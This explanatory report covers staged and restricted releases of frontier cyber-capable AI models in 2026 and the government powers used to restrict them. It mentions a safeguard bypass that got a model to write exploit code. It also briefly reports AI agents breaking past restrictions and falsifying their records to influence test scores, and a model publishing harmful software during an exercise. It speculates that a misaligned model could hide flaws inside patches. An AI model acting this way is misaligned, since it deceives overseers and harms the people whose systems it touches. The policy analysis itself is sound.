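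According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers dismissed OpenAI's original decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt that exaggerated the danger. EFF, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better even if it was right to withhold the model, and warned against hinting at dangers without evidence. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, argued that withholding it slowed research on detecting fake text more than it slowed people copying the model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

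The critics were right that GPT-2 was easy to replicate and that the harms OpenAI feared did not appear during those nine months. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI was sincere, since a company can be cautious and also enjoy the publicity. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not see every misuse. It had published the weights at each stage, so it could not monitor the people running the model or withdraw it.

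Most restricted releases now keep the weights on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and users send requests to the model. The developer can then record what users do, block some requests and cut off an account. These controls only work while the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

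### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had already found thousands of unknown flaws in important software. The company withheld the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws before criminals had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

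Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, that it withheld the model because no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm. It also expected other companies to build equally capable models soon, so it meant Glasswing to give defenders a head start as well as to limit access.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

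Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' total, because the flaws are in private code or the partners have not disclosed them yet. Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects provides better evidence. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 91% were real but agreed with the severity rating for only 62%, as the model tended to overrate flaws.

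Finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes.

### Unauthorised access

The restriction failed on the first day. A private Discord group told Bloomberg that it had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April (Tech Brew, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when the story came out two weeks later. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said that it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

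The group had apparently not stolen the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But Anthropic had carefully chosen about 50 organisations, and the leak came through a supplier whose role did not involve using the model for defence. Each approved organisation has employees and contractors with their own accounts, so many more people could leak access than there are approved organisations. Later programmes put more emphasis on how users log in.

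### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

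A week later the company released one model to everyone as Claude Fable 5 and, with some safeguards removed, to Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what people ask Fable 5. If a request involves hacking, most kinds of biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately made the classifiers too cautious.

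On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release. On 9 June it judged them strong enough. It had been working on them for months, and outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for almost any request. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic had never published a score or failure rate that the safeguards had to meet, so nobody outside the company could tell what had changed that week or whether a competitor's plans had affected the decision.

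Anthropic also began keeping all requests to these models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. An attacker can split a harmful project into many harmless-looking requests, and a company that deletes each one immediately cannot connect them. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule for some customers. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the company is preparing a system that will monitor requests on a customer's own computers. Until it is ready, these customers can use the model without that monitoring and without Anthropic keeping their data.

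Anthropic kept widening access, apart from an interruption when the US government ordered a suspension. In August it let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code without giving them the model itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask the model to write an attack. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the less restricted version through separate programmes.

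### How OpenAI and Anthropic verify users

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), an AI-written news report. The launch coincided with the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Anthropic started by withholding a whole model from the public, while OpenAI gave the public its main model and removed some of the restrictions for people who proved their identity.

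OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for a working attack on a flaw that is already public. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 either flags the conversation or declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system is affected. For a verified user, the same model builds the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on. Defenders need such an attack to reproduce the flaw and be sure they have fixed it.

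A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, refuses even fewer requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes it as a preview for a smaller group of approved partners. OpenAI still blocks requests that could contribute to real harm.

Anthropic moved closer to this approach on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with its existing verification scheme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduces three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), says that Anthropic blocks fewer requests at each higher tier but checks users' identity and security more strictly. The table leaves out the highest tier, Specialized Access.

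| Access | Who can have it | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ordinary GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General use, with standard limits on hacking | An ordinary account |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Defensive work such as reproducing known flaws | Proof of identity |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group of approved partners | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences | Stricter verification, monitoring and secure login |
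| Anthropic: public models | Anyone | General use, with most cyber work blocked | 30-day records by default for Fable |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individual researchers | Monitoring networks, responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Records kept; stronger login by 15 December 2026 |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences | Stricter checks than for Defense Access |

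Through verification, the developer learns who opened an account, but a criminal might steal the account or an employee might misuse it. Both companies therefore require logins that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals have to switch on OpenAI's advanced account security, while organisations can instead attest that their own login system meets the standard. This is easier for large companies, but OpenAI has to trust what they say.

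The developer also has to judge whether a task is permitted. A security tester attacking a client's network and a criminal attacking a victim may send the model identical requests, and the client's permission is usually in a contract that the model isn't given. Records help the developer investigate, but by then the attack may already have happened.

### When a head start helps

Anthropic's case for Glasswing depends on defenders fixing most of the flaws that a model like Mythos can find before criminals get a similar model. Otherwise, the restriction will mainly have postponed the problem.

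Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
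| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over these 164 days, the number of reports grew by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23. If both rates stay the same, the backlog after *t* more weeks will be

4,458 + (149 − 23) × *t*

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By the end of that period, in early June 2027, the backlog would be about 8,300. To clear it by then, maintainers would have to patch about 13 times as fast as they have so far. They would have to patch six or seven times as fast even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

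However, some reports in the backlog do not describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without having an outside firm check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, looked at 34 of the reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). He confirmed six as low severity and had not finished assessing the other nine. If every unchecked report were as unreliable as these, and all nine undecided ones turned out to be real, about 3,300 of the 5,087 reports would describe real flaws, and maintainers would still have patched only 19% of them.

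VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, is harsher. Garrity divides the 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public ledger by all 37,966 findings, which gives a fix rate of about 0.6%. This is unfair to the maintainers, because most of the findings are unchecked candidates and maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Garrity also interprets a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second report of a bug that Anthropic itself had already found, so the jump is evidence of poor sorting.

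His other criticism, that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, deserves more weight. His evidence is that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly registered flaws he credits to the company. This could also mean that the scheme is working, since maintainers usually fix a flaw before its details become public. It would be more informative to know how many of the unpatched flaws a criminal with a similar model could use.

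Even a slow head start is better than none, because the flaws existed before Anthropic looked for them and 629 now have a patch. But the benefit does not grow in proportion to the number of patches, because an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw. Suppose a company's systems have ten serious flaws and each has a 90% chance of being fixed in time. If the chances are independent, the company has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of fixing all ten. Raising the share of flaws patched from 12% to 50% would still leave almost every such company exposed, so it makes sense to fix the worst flaws in the most widely used software first.

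A patch also protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for an already public flaw in Windows. Once criminals have such a model, anyone who takes weeks to install an update will be exposed for nearly all of that time.

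Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair shared code. By 22 May, business customers had used an Anthropic tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 30 times the weekly rate for the open-source reports. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to anyone. The main shortage seems to be people with the time and authority to change the code, and restricting access to a better model does nothing to relieve that shortage. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, but the fund provides credits for using Anthropic's models. As The Next Web points out, credits mostly help projects that already have people to do the work.

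### A model with its own aims inside the permitted group

Vetting users does not stop a model from doing something nobody asked for, as in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. A restricted release may even make it easier for a misaligned model to do harm. Glasswing partners get a version with fewer safeguards, show it the code of some of the world's most important software and in many cases let it write patches. A misaligned model could hide a new flaw in a fix for an old one. No one has reported a Claude model doing this, but the arrangement gives a model far more opportunity to do so than a chat with a member of the public does.

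Anthropic can reply that a person has to approve every patch its scanning service suggests, and that 200 organisations are easier to watch than millions of users. Its audits of Mythos 5 before release did not predict how the model behaved in the break-ins, so they are little help here. Human review is a better safeguard, but Glasswing is short of people who can check code, and reviewers with thousands of patches waiting are likely to look less carefully at each one.

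A stronger argument for restricted release, even when misalignment is the worry, is that a small group doing real work can reveal problems that tests missed, as with OpenAI's long-task model, before millions of people depend on the system. For this to work, users have to look for strange behaviour and report it, and the developer has to limit the model's powers as well as its audience. For example, the developer could let the model read code but not change it, and have somebody else write the fix.

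### The advantage to chosen firms

Glasswing's launch partners included two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and one bank, while their competitors had to wait. Access to a model that finds flaws ten times faster is commercially valuable, and Anthropic, which sells AI services to many of these companies, decided who got it. Governments also got unequal access. Tech Brew cited an Axios report that the US government's cybersecurity agency did not have access in April, and The Next Web mentions that Europe got access only after a standoff. Until October, Mythos 5.1 was open only to some vetted organisations in the United States.

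Anthropic's defence is that these companies maintain software that billions of people use, so fixing a flaw in it also protects their competitors' customers. This is convincing for Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, whose products are very widely used, but less so for a bank, which mainly protects itself and its customers. The advantage has also shrunk as access has widened. Individual researchers can now apply for the lowest tier, and businesses can buy scans by the strongest model without joining the programme.

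*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a more lasting remedy, in which a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, would choose the early users. This would also help users who may be afraid to publish unflattering results in case the developer ends their early access. The developer's decision about whether to widen the release depends partly on such results. A board would need enough technical knowledge to judge applicants and would probably take longer to approve them, which matters when the purpose is to give defenders a head start. Anthropic consults the US government about expanding access to Mythos, but Anthropic and OpenAI both still run their own programmes and choose their own users.

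## Government powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a model

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own early users until June 2026, when the US government began to take part in these decisions. Within four weeks it announced a voluntary vetting scheme, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch to approved customers. Its methods ranged from an export control order backed by criminal penalties to a request with no legal force. Officials in the European Union, California, New York and China have other powers, most of which apply only when a company offers its model to the public.

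### The June executive order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask for that decision while a model is still in development, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early access.

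Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may happen before public release. News reports often described the 30 days as a period before public release instead. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview for partners would release the model to the public about six weeks after handing it over to the government.

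The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but it also preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. The White House has cited the order as proof that no company needs permission to release a model, but the order's wording is narrower than that.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, meaning what a model could do to a computer system. Agencies do not have to assess what the model might do without being asked. Reviews also require the developer's agreement, so a company that keeps a model for its own use can stay outside the scheme.

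### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to chosen partners on 9 June. Three days later it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

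The restriction applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from all customers worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

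The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration maintained that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously when Amazon raised it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

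Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision at a congressional hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the same department, was responsible for such assessments. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

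Anthropic objected on the day it received the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known. It argued that recalling every model with this kind of weakness would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

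The public evidence about the technique favours Anthropic. The company later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models pose. But the government has not published its assessment, so outsiders have seen detailed evidence from only one side. Officials may also have worried that a harmless bypass was a sign of worse ones. That would justify further testing, and perhaps a short halt, but the letter did not specify what Anthropic had to prove to end it.

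### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. It also treats some disclosures inside the United States as "deemed exports", so showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can count as exporting it to that engineer's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

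Lutnick cited a law on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examine whether these provisions cover an online AI service. The order depended on several claims, and a court could have rejected any of them.

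| What the department had to establish | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a controlled technology | Congress allowed interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security | Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the model is needed to develop, produce or use |
| Using the model counts as receiving the technology | A rival could train its own model on a large number of the answers | Users never see the weights or code, and the department had long treated remote use of software as a service |
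| The restriction can cover all foreign nationals | The models' hacking ability could help a foreign intelligence service | The regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia |

The claim about use is the most doubtful. The department published advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think it lacks that power now. A rival could use the model's answers to copy it, but the regulations already allow a similar risk. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

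The department's position is much stronger for employees who can access the weights, because anyone with the weights has the technology itself. This matters for models that a company never releases. Export controls could prevent a developer's foreign staff from working on such a model, and the June letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But the controls would not stop American staff from running the model or prevent it from acting on the company's own machines.

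No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case after access returned. No ruling therefore prevents the department from trying the same approach again. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a technical threshold for all developers, so that developers would at least know in advance which models might face controls.

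### How the two models came back

David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote in a post quoted by InfoQ (2026) that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue", after which Fable could return to general release.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline.

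Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the government was worried about misuse, because it could check a list of Mythos users but not everyone who might open a Fable account. It would make little sense if officials had doubted the model's own aims, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and evidence about its aims would have counted for or against both.

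Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for the original order looks weaker.

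Beyond repairing the fault, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The legal restriction on Mythos 5 had also ended, but Anthropic continued to coordinate with officials before restoring access for its other Project Glasswing partners.

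Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating bypasses, so that future decisions would be less arbitrary. The scale measures how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On the evidence Anthropic has published, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. An agreed scale could also help a government decide when a bypass is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model, although companies would then be helping to write the test used to regulate them.

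### A request to limit GPT-5.6

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026).

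OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a simple procedure in which OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback on them. Neither side cited a law that required this, and officials could not rely on the executive order's voluntary framework because it did not exist yet.

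OpenAI tested whether the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, could attack two web browsers by itself. The model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not complete one, and OpenAI concluded that it was below the company's Critical threshold. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI agreed to the preview as a short-term step but objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default, arguing that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

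CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a general launch. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Outsiders don't know what the changes were, so they cannot tell what condition the model had to meet.

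| Model | Government's authority | Restriction began | Limited access | General access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export control letter | 12 June | None | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Export control letter | 12 June | 26 June, for over 100 US organisations | Never intended; legal control ended 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Request, with no law cited | 26 June, at launch | 26 June, for about 20 customers | 9 July |

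OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic's models offline. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this must have influenced OpenAI's decision. Kessler's testimony to Congress supports this. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

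### Who chooses the customers

In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use new frontier models. ChinaTechNews' reprint of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) adds that the government was doing this through a programme called Gold Eagle, and that it now had to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

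The two accounts could both be true. The White House may be right that no law requires approval, while companies still wait for it because they fear an export control order. The government had also named the organisations that could use Mythos 5 in June, so it would not be surprising if it played a similar role in later releases. But the reports rely on anonymous sources and do not show how often officials have rejected a customer.

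Critics from different parties object to the lack of rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding who gets access with no law, process or oversight. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an informal licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Sacks instead warned that restricting access could undermine America's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

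The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its release. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This is a serious gap because developers that publish a model's weights cannot withdraw them later, so they most need an early review.

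Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses officials worry about most. These risks do not justify hiding the procedure, such as how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge a decision. Under the order's own terms, nobody can use it to enforce a right against the government in court, so a developer or customer that officials turn away would need some other legal ground to challenge the decision.

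The New York Times reported that in December the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced tighter access to the findings and new safeguards, but no pause. Unlike the June restrictions, the request concerned what the companies did with models in their own laboratories. Like those restrictions, it addressed the risk of dangerous knowledge reaching other people, not the risk of a model acting for reasons of its own.

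### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission clearer powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Before it can ask for measures against a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, it must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern.

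The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may discuss the problem with the provider before acting, and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. This process could take longer than an American export control letter, but the company would know which rule it had allegedly broken.

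The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act mainly covers models on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development before release, and its preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps with a company's experiments would probably be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover an unreleased model that writes much of the code for a commercial service, because the company might need the model to provide that service.

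A voluntary code of practice goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done, promise to continue developing or using a covered model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code lists loss of control among these risks, and signatories also agree to consider a model's "propensities", such as a tendency to deceive people or resist changes to its goals. Of the rules discussed here, these come closest to addressing what a model is trying to do. But developers judge the risks themselves, and the Commission's power to withdraw a model is of little use before release.

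### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is weaker than the EU's law in that it gives state officials no power to stop or recall a model, but stronger in that it covers models that a company uses only internally.

The largest frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

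Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. One kind, directly relevant to misalignment, is when a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is arguable whether the Hugging Face break-in met that definition. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and falsified some of their records, but they did so during a test of cyber ability, apparently to influence their scores.

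Reporting to the state under SB 53 does not oblige a developer to pause. A company could disclose that a model had deceived it, follow its published framework and continue using the model. The law can still lead indirectly to a pause if the developer has promised one in its framework, because breaking that promise would be a violation. This gives developers a reason to promise less, and the law does not prevent them from writing a framework with few firm commitments.

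New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the only provision that would have let the state block a release on safety grounds. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

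### China

China's main rules for generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, have applied since August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

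These powers over public access are strong, but the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. They also focus mainly on illegal content, personal data and security. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 discusses the danger of people losing control of AI, but it is not binding.

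### The November lawsuit

A court could, in principle, halt development that no regulator has the power to stop. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

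The suit had not stopped the work by early December, when Anthropic and OpenAI were still testing unreleased models. An early obstacle for the groups is that California requires private plaintiffs in such cases to have lost money or property through the practice they challenge. An organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it had to divert staff and resources to deal with the practice. It would still have to persuade a judge that developing a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice even when no specific law forbids it.

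If the groups won, the order could apply to training and internal use as well as public releases, making it broader than anything the US government did in June. The court would also need to decide what evidence could end the halt. The executives' warnings might help establish that the risk is serious, but they do not provide a test for when a particular model is safe enough to develop further.

### Misuse or the model's own aims

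None of these powers requires anyone to understand a model's aims before a restriction ends. The table shows how far each power extends and what officials or plaintiffs must establish.

| Power | What it can do | Can it reach a model used only inside a company? | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Arrange a review before release | Only if the developer agrees | Cyber ability |
| US export controls | Forbid access by foreign nationals without a licence | Partly, through foreign staff | Risk to national security |
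| EU AI Act | Require mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Mostly not | Breach of duties, or systemic risk, including loss of control |
| California's SB 53 | Penalise failures to publish, report or follow a framework | Yes, but it cannot order a halt | Compliance with the developer's duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Penalise similar failures | Yes, but it cannot order a halt | Compliance with the developer's duties |
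| China's interim measures | Suspend a public service | No | Content and security rules |
| November lawsuit, if it succeeds | Stop development by court order | Yes | An unfair business practice |

The US restrictions of June 2026 were about misuse, and later events showed that a review focused on misuse can miss other dangers. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July, 11 days after releasing the model to the public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had published harmful software on a real site during an exercise. The government had cleared a list of outside users for each model, but none of those users caused the harm in either case. Neither the restrictions nor the known conditions for lifting them dealt with what the models might do during a company's own tests. CAISI has not published its full tests, so it may have looked for such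 behaviour and not found it.

A workable law would need conditions that are narrower than "understanding the model's aims" and that someone can check. Under that broad condition, a regulator might have accepted Anthropic's first, mistaken explanation of its own incidents.

The European Commission already has some of the powers needed to apply such a rule. It can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and demand access to the model and its source code. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by alerting the Commission to a danger. These powers are the closest existing legal route to a compulsory alignment audit by outsiders, but for most models the Commission can use them only after the developer has put the model on the market.

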